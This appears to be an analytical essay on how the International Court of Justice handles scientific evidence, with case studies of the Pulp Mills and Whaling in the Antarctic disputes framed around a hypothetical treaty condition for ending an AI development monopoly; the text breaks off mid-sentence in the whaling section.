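# International courts judging scientific and technical questions

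## How an international court establishes technical facts

International courts settle disputes between states by applying international law, and some of those disputes depend on questions of science or engineering. A treaty would lead to such disputes if it gave one international body, an exclusive AI consortium, the sole right to develop the most advanced AI until certain technical conditions held. If states disagreed about whether one of those conditions had been met, could judges competently decide who was right?

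The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the principal court of the United Nations. Yusuf (2018), *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, a speech he gave to the UN General Assembly's legal committee as the Court's president, describes two ways science enters its cases. Some treaties include a scientific measure, as the 1982 law of the sea convention does in defining the outer continental shelf. Others use ordinary words, such as a duty not to pollute, but only scientific methods can establish what happened. An AI ending condition would probably raise both problems, because the treaty would name a technical property of AI systems and somebody would have to test for it.

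### The judges and their powers

The ICJ has fifteen judges, no two from the same state. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs it, a judge must either qualify for the highest judicial office in their own country or have recognised competence in international law. Neither qualification concerns science. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect the judges in separate votes for nine-year terms. A state with no national on the bench may choose an extra judge for its case, but that judge must meet the same conditions. The Court's *Rules of Court* (1978), its code of procedure, provide for smaller chambers that handle one category of case, which is the closest the system comes to technical specialisation. The Court must consider its members' special knowledge when filling such a chamber, but it still chooses from the same fifteen judges.

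Only states can be parties, and the Court can hear a case only if both sides have consented, either for that dispute alone or in advance through a treaty or a standing declaration. The Court has little power to make states provide evidence. It may call on a party to produce a document, and if the party refuses, the Court takes formal note of the refusal.

A judgment binds only the parties, and there is no appeal. A state can ask for revision, but it must point to a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time of the judgment. It must also apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment. Under these rules, a concealed test result might reopen a case. A change in the technology after the judgment probably would not, because it was not yet a fact when the Court ruled.

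### Where the expertise comes from

Judges without scientific training can get technical help in six ways, which differ in who picks the expert and how much of the expert's advice the parties can see and challenge.

| Source | Who chooses | Who may question | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-appointed expert | One side | Lawyers for both sides, and the judges | Name and topics in advance, written evidence, live testimony |
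| Expert acting as counsel | One side | The judges only | The speech in court |
| Court-appointed expert | The Court, after hearing the parties | The judges, and the parties if the Court so orders | The Court's instructions and the report, with a right to comment |
| Assessor | The judges, by secret ballot | The judges, in private | Identity and a public declaration, none of the advice |
| Unnamed internal expert | The Court and its staff office | The judges, in private | Nothing |
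| Outside findings | The body that made them picks its own specialists | Often nobody, since the specialists need not appear | The document itself |

Most technical evidence comes from the parties, usually through experts they appoint. Before the hearing, each side sends the Court a list of the experts it plans to call and the points they will address, and the other side gets a copy. Each expert solemnly declares that the testimony will be truthful and sincere, and then lawyers for both sides ask questions under the president's control. The Rules leave the order of examination largely open. *Reappraising the Role of Experts in Recent Cases* (Devaney, 2021) describes hearings in 2013 at which experts first testified for the side that had called them, for up to half an hour, and then answered the other side's questions for up to an hour. By 2015 the Court had replaced the opening testimony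 with a written summary, so questioning began with cross-examination.

Cross-examination can expose a weak method or divided loyalties, but it cannot make a party's expert neutral. Yusuf observed that no state would sensibly call an expert who might undermine its case. Neither the Statute nor the Rules expressly require experts to be independent, and lawyers often work with them on their reports in exchanges that the other side never sees. Devaney proposes that the Court refuse to hear anyone as an independent expert if they helped draft a party's written submissions.

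A state can avoid cross-examination of its scientist by putting the scientist on its legal team. Article 42 of the Statute allows parties to bring counsel, who make speeches rather than testify. Counsel do not have to declare that they will tell the truth, and the opposing side cannot question them. Judges can question them under Article 61 of the Rules, but counsel may answer later. Yusuf therefore considers what such experts tell the Court untested. The Court objected to the practice in 2010 and then began writing to parties before hearings to ask that their experts appear as witnesses. By 2018, Yusuf thought the practice had ended.

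Under Article 50 of the Statute, the Court may also entrust an inquiry or an expert opinion to any person or body it selects. It first hears the parties, then issues an order setting the questions and the number of experts, whom it pays from its own funds. The parties receive the report and may comment on it, but their right to question its writers is less settled. Çakır (2026) writes in *Uluslararası Adalet Divanı’nın Bilirkişilere Yaklaşımına İlişkin Bir Değerlendirme*, a Turkish study of the Court's approach to experts, that court-appointed experts do not face cross-examination because they are appointed for their independence. However, Devaney reports that in 2016 the Court ordered two of its own experts to attend the hearing and answer questions from the parties' lawyers, so exempting them from questioning is at most the Court's usual practice.

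The Court had used this power only four times by October 2018. Yusuf defended this restraint, arguing that judges must not hand their decision to an outsider and that an expert the Court sends to find facts may relieve one side of having to prove them. He thought the power was most useful where the parties disagree on a scientific point that the Court cannot avoid. Even then, the expert needs the parties' cooperation, since the Court cannot compel a state to open its territory to a site visit. In a dispute about AI, where the evidence would be in laboratories and data centres, a refusal could leave the expert with very little to examine.

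An assessor would work more closely with the judges than any other kind of expert, joining their deliberations without a vote. Because these deliberations are secret, the parties would never learn what the assessor had told the judges. Neither the ICJ nor its interwar predecessor ever appointed one. Çakır attributes this to the judges' unease about an outsider who might sway the result, but thinks the growing technical content of disputes makes an appointment more likely, especially in a specialised chamber.

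The Court's private consultation of unnamed internal experts has caused a sharper dispute. Critics call these specialists *experts fantômes*, or ghost experts. Yusuf replied that they are neither ghosts nor experts. They are temporary staff of the Registry, the Court's administrative office, who give information to judges who ask for it but write no reports, so there is nothing to send to the parties. Another judge made the same defence, saying that the staff help judges understand the scientific points in dispute. Devaney later answered that this is arguably just what a court-appointed expert does. Devaney's argument is stronger. Yusuf's reply explains the staff's legal status, but if one of them gives a judge a mistaken account of a technical point, no party can correct it because no party knows about it.

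Outside findings come from a body that is neither the Court nor a party, such as a UN inquiry or a scientific panel. A party can attach them to its written case like any other document. The Court may also ask intergovernmental organisations for information, and it must receive information they send on their own initiative. If the dispute concerns the meaning of the treaty that founded the organisation, the Court's registrar must notify the organisation and send it the written pleadings. An AI consortium that states founded by treaty as an intergovernmental organisation could therefore give the judges its view, though it could not be a party to the case. Outside findings also have some advantage in credibility. As Yusuf noted, the Court is wary of material prepared specially for a case, and that concern does not apply to a report written before the dispute began.

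### Burden and standard of proof

Suppose two states share a lake, and a treaty bans fishing there until the trout stock reaches 1,000 tonnes. State A announces that the stock has reached that level and wants to fish. State B disagrees, and they go to court.

Part of the dispute may concern law. Whether "stock" includes young fish, for example, is a question about what the treaty means, and the ICJ answers such questions itself. In Yusuf's account, this holds even where states have expressed their obligations in scientific terms, because the Court is supposed to know the law and cannot leave its interpretation to others. The more of a dispute the judges treat as interpretation, the less they need experts. Yusuf acknowledged that deciding which questions are legal can be controversial. In a case over whaling, some judges thought that the treaty's words belonged to another field of knowledge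 and that the Court should have appointed experts.

The size of the trout stock is a question of fact, and the burden of proof determines which side loses if nobody can establish it. At the ICJ, the state that asserts a fact has to prove it, so the burden falls on State A. If the surveys are too patchy to support any conclusion, State A loses and the ban stays, even though nobody has shown that the stock is below 1,000 tonnes. A treaty's wording can shift the burden. If this treaty had let the ban lapse after ten years unless the stock was still too small, State B would probably have had to prove that it was still too small.

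The standard of proof is the degree of certainty that the evidence must reach. Suppose State A's surveys make it 70 per cent likely that the stock has passed 1,000 tonnes. State A wins under the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard in common-law countries such as England, which requires a likelihood above 50 per cent. It loses under the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lawyers often put at 90 to 95 per cent, according to *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University. In many continental European systems, judges avoid percentages and ask whether they are personally convinced. Bills adds a second dimension, the weight of the evidence, meaning how complete the record is. One survey and thirty surveys might each yield 70 per cent, but a decision based on thirty is better supported.

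Bills catalogued the wording of the ICJ's judgments in disputes between states, then studied selected cases in depth, and found no default standard of proof. The Court often does not state its standard, and when it gives an indication, the wording varies with what is at stake. It has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide and "conclusive" evidence for grave charges such as the unlawful use of force. For other claims that a state is responsible for a wrong, it has lately settled on "convincing" evidence. In boundary disputes it usually looks for "sufficient" evidence, which Bills takes to be close to the balance of probabilities.

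The Court has never explained how it ranks gravity on this scale. In one case it required convincing evidence of torture and apparently something less for other human rights violations. Bills explains the pattern by arguing that judges have wide discretion over evidence but depend on the consent of the states before them, and grow more cautious as the legal and reputational consequences of an adverse finding become more serious. This is a plausible reading of the cases, but it gives states little guidance on preparing their evidence.

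An ending condition would not fit neatly anywhere on this scale. Yusuf separates claims that a state has broken an obligation from requests that the Court declare the parties' rights, and a dispute over an ending condition could well be the second kind. No state would be accused of a breach, and in boundary cases where that is true, the standard has been lenient. But Bills found an exception: a state that relies on a tacit agreement to fix a permanent sea boundary needs "compelling" evidence, because the finding has such large consequences. Ending an AI monopoly might be at least as hard to undo as fixing a sea boundary. The drafters of a treaty could spare the judges this choice by writing the standard of proof into the text.

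### Reviewing somebody else's finding

In the example so far, the judges themselves decide how many trout there are. This is the ICJ's declared practice. In a 2010 judgment that Yusuf quoted, the court said it would "make its own determination of the facts" from the evidence before it. Now suppose the treaty gives the counting to a joint fisheries commission, which reports 900 tonnes, and State A challenges the report in court.

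The standard of review is how closely the judges then examine the commission's work. Under the lightest standard, they ask only whether the commission acted in good faith. Under a closer one, they ask whether it followed the treaty's procedure, dealt with the contrary surveys and reached a figure the evidence could reasonably support. Under the strictest, they set the commission's figure aside and decide the number themselves, applying the burden and standard of proof as before.

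Reviewing the report and finding the fact can lead to different results. Judges who review for reasonableness might think 1,050 tonnes more likely but still uphold 900, because the surveys were consistent with either figure. They might also strike down the report because the commission ignored a major survey, without finding that the stock had reached 1,000 tonnes. State A would then win its case but still be unable to fish until the commission counted again, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

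Review also requires less scientific expertise from judges. A lawyer who could never run a fish survey can tell whether a report answers the objections to it. But a mistaken finding survives review if it is well argued, and this is a bigger problem when the body that makes the finding has something to lose. If the fisheries commission would have to close once fishing resumed, State A would have good reason to want a fresh count. States outside an AI consortium would be in the same position if the consortium itself certified whether the condition for ending it had been met.

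## Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (2010): judges weigh river chemistry without their own experts

Argentina accused Uruguay of letting a pulp mill pollute the river on their border, and both governments filed thousands of measurements to support opposite conclusions. The Court promised to make its own determination of the facts. It appointed no expert and decided the case on the parties' evidence. Two judges dissented because they thought judges could not competently assess that evidence on their own.

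### The treaty and the two mills

In 1975 the two states signed the Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty on how they would share the river. The treaty created a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU, to write water quality standards and monitor the river. Each state has one vote, so CARU can decide nothing unless both agree.

Articles 7 to 12 of the treaty set out what a state must do before it builds anything that could affect the water. The state first informs CARU, which has 30 days to judge whether the works might significantly damage the other state. If CARU thinks they might, or cannot agree, the planning state sends its neighbour the technical details, and the neighbour has 180 days to respond. If the neighbour objects, the two states have 180 days to negotiate. If they still disagree, either can take the dispute to the ICJ.

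Uruguay authorised two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos without following these steps. The Spanish company ENCE received its first environmental permit in October 2003 but gave up the site three years later. The Finnish company Botnia received one in February 2005 and opened its Orion mill in November 2007. Opponents in Argentina blocked a bridge to Fray Bentos for three years, according to AFP's *Argentina, Uruguay strike deal over paper mill* (2010).

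Argentina applied to the Court on 4 May 2006, before either mill was operating. Two months later the judges declined to halt construction while the case continued. By the hearings in September 2009, Orion had been running for almost two years, so the dispute had shifted from a mill's possible effects on the river to its actual effects.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate before authorising construction. It found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not broken its substantive duties, including the duty to prevent pollution. The court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and treated its declaration of the procedural breach as a sufficient remedy. Each state had chosen one extra judge for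 the case, and in both votes these judges sided with the states that had chosen them.

### Scientists who spoke as counsel

Argentina and Uruguay both had their scientists address the Court as counsel, not as witnesses. Argentina's included Howard Wheater, a hydrologist at Imperial College London, and Juan Carlos Colombo, an environmental chemist at the National University of La Plata. Uruguay's included Neil McCubbin, an engineer. The Court objected that people who give evidence from scientific knowledge or personal experience should testify as experts or witnesses so that the other side can question them, but it attached no consequence to the practice in this case.

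*Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* was blunter, calling the practice unhelpful to the Court and unfair to the other party. Greenwood wrote that the problem was worse in this case because some of the speakers had helped prepare the scientific reports in evidence. Colombo was one of them, and the judges referred to Argentina's main scientific study as the "Colombo Report". Greenwood thought the practice was less unfair because both sides had used it. The judges still had to assess two sets of scientific claims that no opposing lawyer had tested.

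The parties also disagreed about which written reports to trust. Uruguay wanted the Court to treat studies by the parties' hired experts with caution and give "special weight" to those by the International Finance Corporation (IFC) and its consultants. The IFC, a World Bank affiliate, had lent money to the project. Argentina argued that the Court should consider both the author's independence and the quality of the data and analysis. The Court adopted neither test, saying it could decide the case without a general ruling on the experts' independence. It said it would principally weigh the data rather than the conflicting interpretations of them.

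This is an attractive way to deal with partisan experts, since a measurement can be accurate whoever takes it. But it works best for questions that a measurement can answer by itself, such as whether the water contains enough oxygen. Deciding whether a mill caused algae to grow also requires interpreting the measurements.

The judges relied heavily on findings from EcoMetrix, a consultancy that the IFC had hired to study the mill's likely effects and then monitor it. EcoMetrix worked for neither state, but according to *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith* (2010), its monitoring reviews drew on data from Uruguay's water company and environment agency (DINAMA), Botnia itself and some independent laboratories. The analysis was therefore more independent than the data. The IFC, as a lender, also had a stake in the mill's success.

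### What Argentina had to prove

Argentina argued that Uruguay had to prove the mill would not cause significant damage, because the river treaty took a precautionary approach. Under that approach, states should guard against serious environmental harm before the science is certain. Alternatively, Argentina argued, the burden of proof fell equally on both sides. The Court rejected both arguments. It said that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, and it found nothing in the text that divided the burden equally.

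The Court expected Uruguay to co-operate by supplying evidence it held. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to information about the mill's discharges. The judges replied that Argentina had produced plenty of its own data and had been able to see Uruguay's, so it had suffered no disadvantage.

The judges also narrowed what had to be proved. The treaty defined pollution as introducing substances with "harmful effects", and the Court judged harm by CARU's standards and each state's own regulations. It also read the duty to prevent pollution as one of due diligence, so Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with care, but did not have to guarantee a clean river. In many instances the judges could therefore ask whether a chemical's measured level was within a limit that a regulator had already set, rather than what the chemical does to a river.

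A reading above the limit did not always help Argentina's case. On 9 January 2008 the mill's effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated and similar organic compounds, more than twice the permitted 6. But the permit allowed the mill to average its results over a year, so Argentina had to show a lasting problem, and the Court saw no convincing evidence that the reading was more than an isolated episode.

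The Court never said how strong the proof had to be, which fits Bills's finding that it often leaves its standard unstated. In different places it found no "clear", "convincing", "sufficient" or "conclusive" evidence. Greenwood argued for the balance of probabilities because he thought the higher standard that the Court uses for genocide would make environmental claims nearly impossible to prove. He thought Argentina failed to meet even the lower standard.

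### Four disputed findings

Fish and other river life need dissolved oxygen, and CARU required at least 5.6 milligrams per litre. At the hearings, Argentina claimed for the first time that the average had fallen to 3.8 since the mill opened, citing figures from Uruguay's state water company. Uruguay replied that Argentina had misread the figures. They were for *oxidabilidad*, the demand for oxygen, which is low in clean water.

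The Court accepted that an average of 3.8 milligrams of dissolved oxygen, if proven, would violate the standard. It then compared the claim with the other records. Every sample that EcoMetrix reported between February and October 2008 was above the minimum, and DINAMA's figures for early 2009 averaged 9.4. Argentina's own scientists had described oxygen levels as normal for the season, and their hundreds of measurements broadly agreed with DINAMA's. Levels were also the same upstream and downstream of the mill. The judges found the claim unproven. An expert would probably have added little, because the judges already had an agreed limit and consistent measurements from both sides.

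Phosphorus feeds algae, and both sides agreed that the river contained a lot of it. Neither CARU nor Argentina had set a water quality standard for phosphorus, so the Court used Uruguay's. Uruguay limited discharges to 5 milligrams per litre, and the mill's effluent averaged only 0.59 in 2008. The river exceeded Uruguay's separate limit of 0.025 milligrams per litre for water used for purposes such as drinking and bathing, but its phosphorus content had been high before the mill opened. According to Uruguay's figures, which Argentina did not dispute, about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus entered the river each year. The mill contributed some 15 tonnes in 2008, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, which the Court called insignificant. The Court also took into account Uruguay's steps to compensate for the discharge, including an agreement to treat the sewage of Fray Bentos, and found no breach.

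In its 2005 assessment, which the Court quoted, DINAMA expected the mill to release 20 tonnes of phosphorus and 200 tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly what a city of 65,000 people would discharge in untreated sewage. Algal growths in the river were already becoming more frequent and more intense, so DINAMA accepted the discharge only on condition that somebody compensated for it. The same quantity of phosphorus can be a tiny share of the river's annual load and as much as a small city's sewage contains. Which comparison matters more depends partly on how quickly the river carries the discharge away.

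On 4 February 2009 a mass of algae appeared in the river and soon vanished. Argentina blamed nutrients from the mill, pointing to effluent products in the algae and to satellite images of chlorophyll. Uruguay suggested that the bloom had started far upstream, or that extra sewage during the carnival in the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú had caused it. The Court noted that the two sides appeared to agree that algal growth depends on warmth, slow or reversed flow, and nutrients. It then stated in one sentence that Argentina had not established the mill as the cause. It did not explain why the satellite images and effluent products were not enough, or say that Uruguay's explanation was right.

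Argentina pointed to a rising trend in dioxins, a group of toxic compounds, in the riverbed, where concentrations were generally very low, and to one fish with elevated levels. It did not claim that dioxins exceeded any limit. Uruguay answered that many other industries used the river, that this species of fish, the sábalo, migrates long distances, and that the mill's effluent contained no measurably higher dioxin levels than the river had before. The Court found no clear evidence linking the increase to the mill. One migratory fish is weak evidence under any standard of proof, and a neutral expert would probably have agreed.

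Argentina argued that Uruguay had not considered alternative sites, and that Fray Bentos was a poor choice because the river there sometimes slows or flows backwards. The IFC's 2006 impact study answered the first complaint by showing that Botnia had compared Fray Bentos with three other sites in 2003 and ruled those out for reasons such as a shortage of fresh water or nearby homes.

The second complaint concerned the river's flow. Argentina's scientists had built a three-dimensional model and used sonar to record the current at a range of depths for about a year, while Botnia had used a two-dimensional model. The Court saw "no need" to examine which approach was sounder. It reasoned that CARU "must have taken into account" the river's capacity to absorb discharges when it wrote its water quality standards. The Court could not find a violation on this ground unless Argentina proved that the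 mill's discharges had exceeded those standards.

In the weakest step of the judgment, the Court in effect assumed that CARU had already settled the scientific question, without reviewing whether or how it had done so. The Court cited no CARU study of the flow at Fray Bentos, and noted only that neither party had called CARU's standards inadequate. CARU also had no standard for phosphorus, one of the substances for which a slow or reversed current mattered most.

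### The dissent

In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma agreed that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. They voted against the finding on pollution because they thought the Court's method was too poor for them to say whether the mill was polluting the river.

The dissenting judges argued that, without experts, a court cannot tell whether a two- or three-dimensional model suits a river better, how phosphorus binds to sediment or what chain of events produces an algal bloom. Yet the Court, they said, had listened to the parties, asked "a few token questions", deliberated in private and returned with terse answers that held Argentina to the burden of proof on matters the judges could not fully understand. The dissent's most important point is that judges cannot apply the burden of proof properly unless they can tell whether the evidence falls short.

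The dissenters thought the Court had two good options. Under Article 62 of its Rules, it could have told the parties to produce their experts for questioning. Under Article 50 of its Statute, it could have appointed its own, as it had done in the Corfu Channel case in the 1940s. They preferred the second option, because the parties could have commented on the choice of experts and on their conclusions, but they would have accepted either. They added that other international tribunals, especially World Trade Organization panels, had found ways to bring in outside specialists.

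Al-Khasawneh and Simma also ruled out a third option, consulting unnamed internal experts, whom they called *experts fantômes*. Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, had written that it often employed mapmakers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. Philippe Couvreur, its registrar at the time, had explained that these specialists took an oath of confidentiality. Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the practice might be pardonable when the specialists helped only with minor scientific points, but not in a case like Pulp Mills, where the science was central. They did not allege that the judges had consulted such experts in Pulp Mills.

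The two dissenting judges also accepted that experts would be drawn into legal interpretation, because the court might need their conclusions to work out what "significant" damage means in a particular river. The judges saw this as a reason to consult experts in full public view, though a judge worried about outsiders deciding the case could see it as a reason not to consult them.

The dissenters' final argument depended less on science. Rules such as the duty to use a river equitably are very general, so they thought a court should look closely at whether a state followed the required procedure. If Uruguay had consulted Argentina properly, the two might have chosen a better site. The majority held that a state could break the procedural rules without breaking the substantive ones. Lawyers can readily judge whether one government notified another, but a missed notification is poor evidence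 of what is in the water, and the dissenters did not explain how much it should count.

Judge Yusuf voted with the majority, but in *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* (Yusuf, 2010) he shared the dissenters' concern that the Court had not appointed its own experts. He found the evidence difficult to compare because the two sides had measured the river's flow at different stations, depths and dates, and had sampled the water with different techniques. He thought an expert could explain the facts and say whether a method was scientifically valid without taking over the judges' role, since the judges would still choose which questions to refer, assess the answers and decide what they proved. He warned that factual mistakes could damage the Court's credibility and discourage states from bringing it scientific disputes.

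This differs less than it seems to from his later defence of the Court's restraint, which left room for experts when judges cannot avoid a scientific disagreement. In 2010 he had seen Pulp Mills as such a case. Academic critics agreed with him about the judgment. In *International Environmental Disputes and the Need for Court-Commissioned Independent Experts*, McDermott argued that the Court should use its investigatory powers to identify long-term environmental effects before it reaches legal conclusions. The Court became more active with experts in later cases, according to a thesis by Lima.

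### Was the science too hard, or the evidence too weak?

Keith wrote the fullest defence of the majority. Argentina had ten monitoring sites on the river, DINAMA had sixteen and Botnia had four. Together these sites had produced many thousands of measurements, some from before the mill opened, and neither side challenged the details of the other's data. The results were broadly consistent over time and along the whole stretch of river. Keith argued that an inquiry by the Court could have added little to this record, and that an expert opinion, which neither party had requested, would only have covered issues that the parties' own experts were already debating.

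Keith also denied that the judges had to settle every scientific disagreement. They had to decide whether Argentina had proved its claim, and they could do that without answering some questions, such as how best to measure the river's flow. He found the remaining questions "relatively straightforward".

He drew support from Argentina's own report, which he treated as partly an admission against Argentina's interest. Its scientists had found normal oxygen levels and sodium levels that posed no risk. Their main finding was a set of changes associated with the mill that could be early warnings of more serious damage. Greenwood agreed with Keith about how the Court had assessed the evidence.

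This defence is persuasive about the data but less so about their interpretation. Keith himself said that the parties disagreed mainly about what the measurements meant. If so, favouring data over interpretations did not solve the problem, because the judges then had to interpret the data themselves. It is also odd to reject a neutral expert on the ground that the parties' experts had already addressed the same questions. Those experts disagreed, and those who spoke at the hearings were not cross-examined.

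The dispute over nonylphenols, residues of some industrial detergents, shows where an expert could have helped. Argentina took 46 water samples and reported the highest concentrations near and just downstream of the mill and in the algal bloom. It also found rising levels in the riverbed there. Botnia's officials swore that the mill had never used detergents containing these compounds. Keith acknowledged that DINAMA's monitoring programme covered every disputed substance except this one, so the judges could not compare two sets of measurements as they had for oxygen. They noted Uruguay's denial and found no clear evidence linking the compounds to the mill. A court-appointed expert could have tested the effluent and inspected the mill's purchasing records.

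The answer differs from one finding to the next. The judges handled oxygen well, and the evidence on dioxins was weak no matter who assessed it. On the bloom, nonylphenols and the river's flow, the dissenters were right that the Court could not know how good Argentina's evidence was. An expert might still have concluded that nobody could identify the cause, and Argentina would then have lost anyway, but losing for that reason is different in practice from losing because the judges did not ask a scientist.

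### Article 12: a court that rules before the project starts

Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought that the river treaty had given the Court the task of deciding whether a project was safe to begin. An early warning would count for much more in that decision than in a case about damage that has already happened, where it proves little.

Under Article 12, if the two states cannot agree within 180 days of an objection, they follow the procedure in a later chapter of the treaty. That chapter contains only Article 60, which lets either state bring to the ICJ any dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application that direct negotiations cannot settle.

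Argentina argued that the treaty made the Court the final decision-maker on a disputed project and that Uruguay could not build until the judges had ruled. Uruguay said that such a rule would let one state block a project essential to the other's development. The majority held that Uruguay did not have to wait, because the treaty did not give the Court "the role of deciding in the last resort" whether a project should go ahead. Once negotiations had failed, Uruguay could build at its own risk, and the Court could later decide whether it had complied with the treaty.

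The dissenters focused on the question the judges would answer and left aside whether construction had to stop. In an ordinary case under Article 60, a court reviews past conduct, identifies a breach and chooses a remedy. Under Article 12, they argued, the two states bring in the Court during planning because they cannot agree whether a project "might significantly impair" the river. The Court then becomes "the primary adjudicator on technical and/or scientific matters". It would fully assess the risks and rule on what significant impairment means for this mill on this river. The states could then use the answer to decide whether to build and in what form. The dissenters thought judges could do this only with outside experts, because the effects might take years to accumulate and scientists might disagree about them.

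Greenwood agreed with the majority that neither state had a veto. But if a state came to the Court after negotiations failed, he wrote, the judges would have to determine whether the proposed works would break the treaty's substantive rules. That also requires a technical prediction, but unlike the dissenters, he treated it as an ordinary ruling on whether a state would be breaking the treaty.

Article 12 gives the dissenters' reading little support. It does little more than refer to another provision, and the drafters nowhere described the special role that the two judges found in it. Still, this part of the dissent is probably the closest an ICJ text comes to describing a court that certifies that a technical condition has been met. A condition for ending an AI monopoly could produce a similar case. States would disagree about whether a technical description had been satisfied, negotiations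 would fail, and a court would have to decide before anyone acted on the result.

The majority's approach suggests that judges would not infer such a role from a general clause on settling disputes. States drafting an AI treaty would have to grant it expressly and specify what they may do while a case is pending. Argentina waited almost four years for its judgment, and the mill was running for more than half of that time. If a state could resume frontier AI development at its own risk once talks had failed, the court's ruling might come too late to matter.

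### The monitoring that followed

The Court told both states to keep monitoring the river through CARU. Three months later their presidents agreed on how to do it, in a text published by the United Nations as *Agreement signed by the Presidents of the Argentine Republic* (2010). CARU would set up a scientific committee with two members from each country. The committee could visit each monitored site up to twelve times a year. It would receive a duplicate of every sample and make its results public. It would start with the Orion mill and the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, a river on the Argentine side, so that sites in both states were monitored.

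Argentina and Uruguay (2010) then issued the committee directives that referred expressly to the judgment. Argentina's first two members included Colombo, as MercoPress (2010) reported, so a scientist who had argued the case now helped run the joint testing. Ministers needed another ten hours of talks that November to settle the remaining details, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay and Argentina implement “scientific” accord for joint monitoring* (2010).

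Joint publication took much longer. The committee handed over its first results for joint release in October 2016, according to a summary from CARU (2016). They covered 50 rounds of sampling at the mill and the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, and 32 on the River Uruguay. El Cronista's *Botnia un informe confirma contaminación en los ríos Uruguay y Gualeguaychú* reported that samples from the mouth of the Gualeguaychú exceeded limits for substances including cadmium, nickel and the weedkiller atrazine. The two governments released only a summary, which did not show how far the samples exceeded the limits.

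The committee has since found occasional breaches at the mill. For 2022, CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2025) lists one for faecal bacteria and one for discharge temperature. On one visit that year, the phosphorus load was also above the maximum monthly average.

CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la Planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2026) reports the following year's results from the two states' joint monitoring. The committee visited the mill twelve times and reported on 117 properties of the effluent, and accredited Canadian laboratories did most of the chemical analysis. An Argentine university also tested whether the effluent harmed water fleas, because CARU's rules forbid discharges toxic to aquatic organisms. The tests found no acute toxicity from January to October, but some of the fleas died in November and December. When the university repeated its tests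 with undiluted effluent, it recorded mortality of about 47 per cent in November and 40 per cent in December, against about 6 per cent in clean water. It concluded that something in the samples was affecting the fleas' survival.

The four scientists disagreed about what this meant. Three decided that the effluent had been toxic, because the difference from clean water was statistically significant. The fourth, Eugenio Lorenzo, who had been on Uruguay's delegation at the ICJ, pointed out that CARU's rules describe acute toxicity as "usually" measured by the dose that kills half the organisms, and undiluted effluent had never killed that many. (Some diluted samples had done so in November, but his argument for that month relied on the undiluted ones.) Each state fills two of the four seats, so the majority included appointees of both. All four accepted the count of dead fleas. They disagreed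 about whether a rule that describes the usual way to measure toxicity also sets the minimum for finding it, which a lawyer is better qualified than a chemist to answer.

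## Whaling in the Antarctic (2014): judging a research programme by its own stated aims

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan over its whale hunt in the Southern Ocean but declined to define scientific research. The judges instead compared the hunt with the research aims Japan had set for it, and found that those aims did not explain why Japan planned to kill so many whales. At hearings in the summer of 2013, Australia and Japan had called three scientists to testify, and the other side's lawyers cross-examined all three. Opposing lawyers had not cross-examined the scientists in *Pulp Mills*.

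### The exemption for research whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling dates from 1946. Its member states sit on the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A limit does not bind a member that objects to it in time. In 1982 the commission set the limit for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected to this moratorium but withdrew its objection in 1986.

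Article VIII of the convention allows any member government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling that meets the article's terms is exempt from the rest of the convention. The permit holder must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so selling the meat is legal.

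The convention does not define scientific research. Before a government issues a permit, it must show the proposal to the commission's Scientific Committee, which is made up mostly of scientists nominated by governments. The committee can comment but cannot refuse a permit, and when its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view.

Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in the first season after it became bound by the moratorium. Its first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. The second, JARPA II, began in November 2005 with four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the structure of whale stocks, and improve the management of minke whales. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year under JARPA II, and set no end date.

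Australia sued in May 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise and broke three of the commission's rules: the moratorium, a ban on using factory ships to hunt any whales except minkes, and a ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. New Zealand intervened under the ICJ Statute, which gives a party to a treaty the right to present its interpretation of that treaty to the Court without becoming a party to the case.

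Almost the whole case depended on Article VIII. Abraham (2014) explained in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham* that virtually all of Australia's claims would fail if Japan had issued the permits for purposes of scientific research, and that most would succeed if it had not.

### Three scientists under cross-examination

Eight months before the hearings, the Court asked both governments which experts they intended to call. The experts' full written statements were due by 15 April 2013, and each side then had until the end of May to respond to the other's statements. The hearings opened in late June, so the lawyers had more than two months to study the other side's expert evidence before challenging it.

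Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of Australia's Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. Lawyers and several judges questioned them.

None of the three was neutral. Gales worked for the government that was suing, and Walløe advised one of the few governments that still allowed commercial whaling. The Court appointed no expert of its own and noted that it had not heard directly from any of the Japanese scientists who designed JARPA II.

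Walløe defended the programme on several points. He testified that it had already provided valuable information about the Antarctic ecosystem, and that the minke target seemed to be "of the right magnitude" according to his own calculations, which he did not give to the Court. But he also made a series of concessions:

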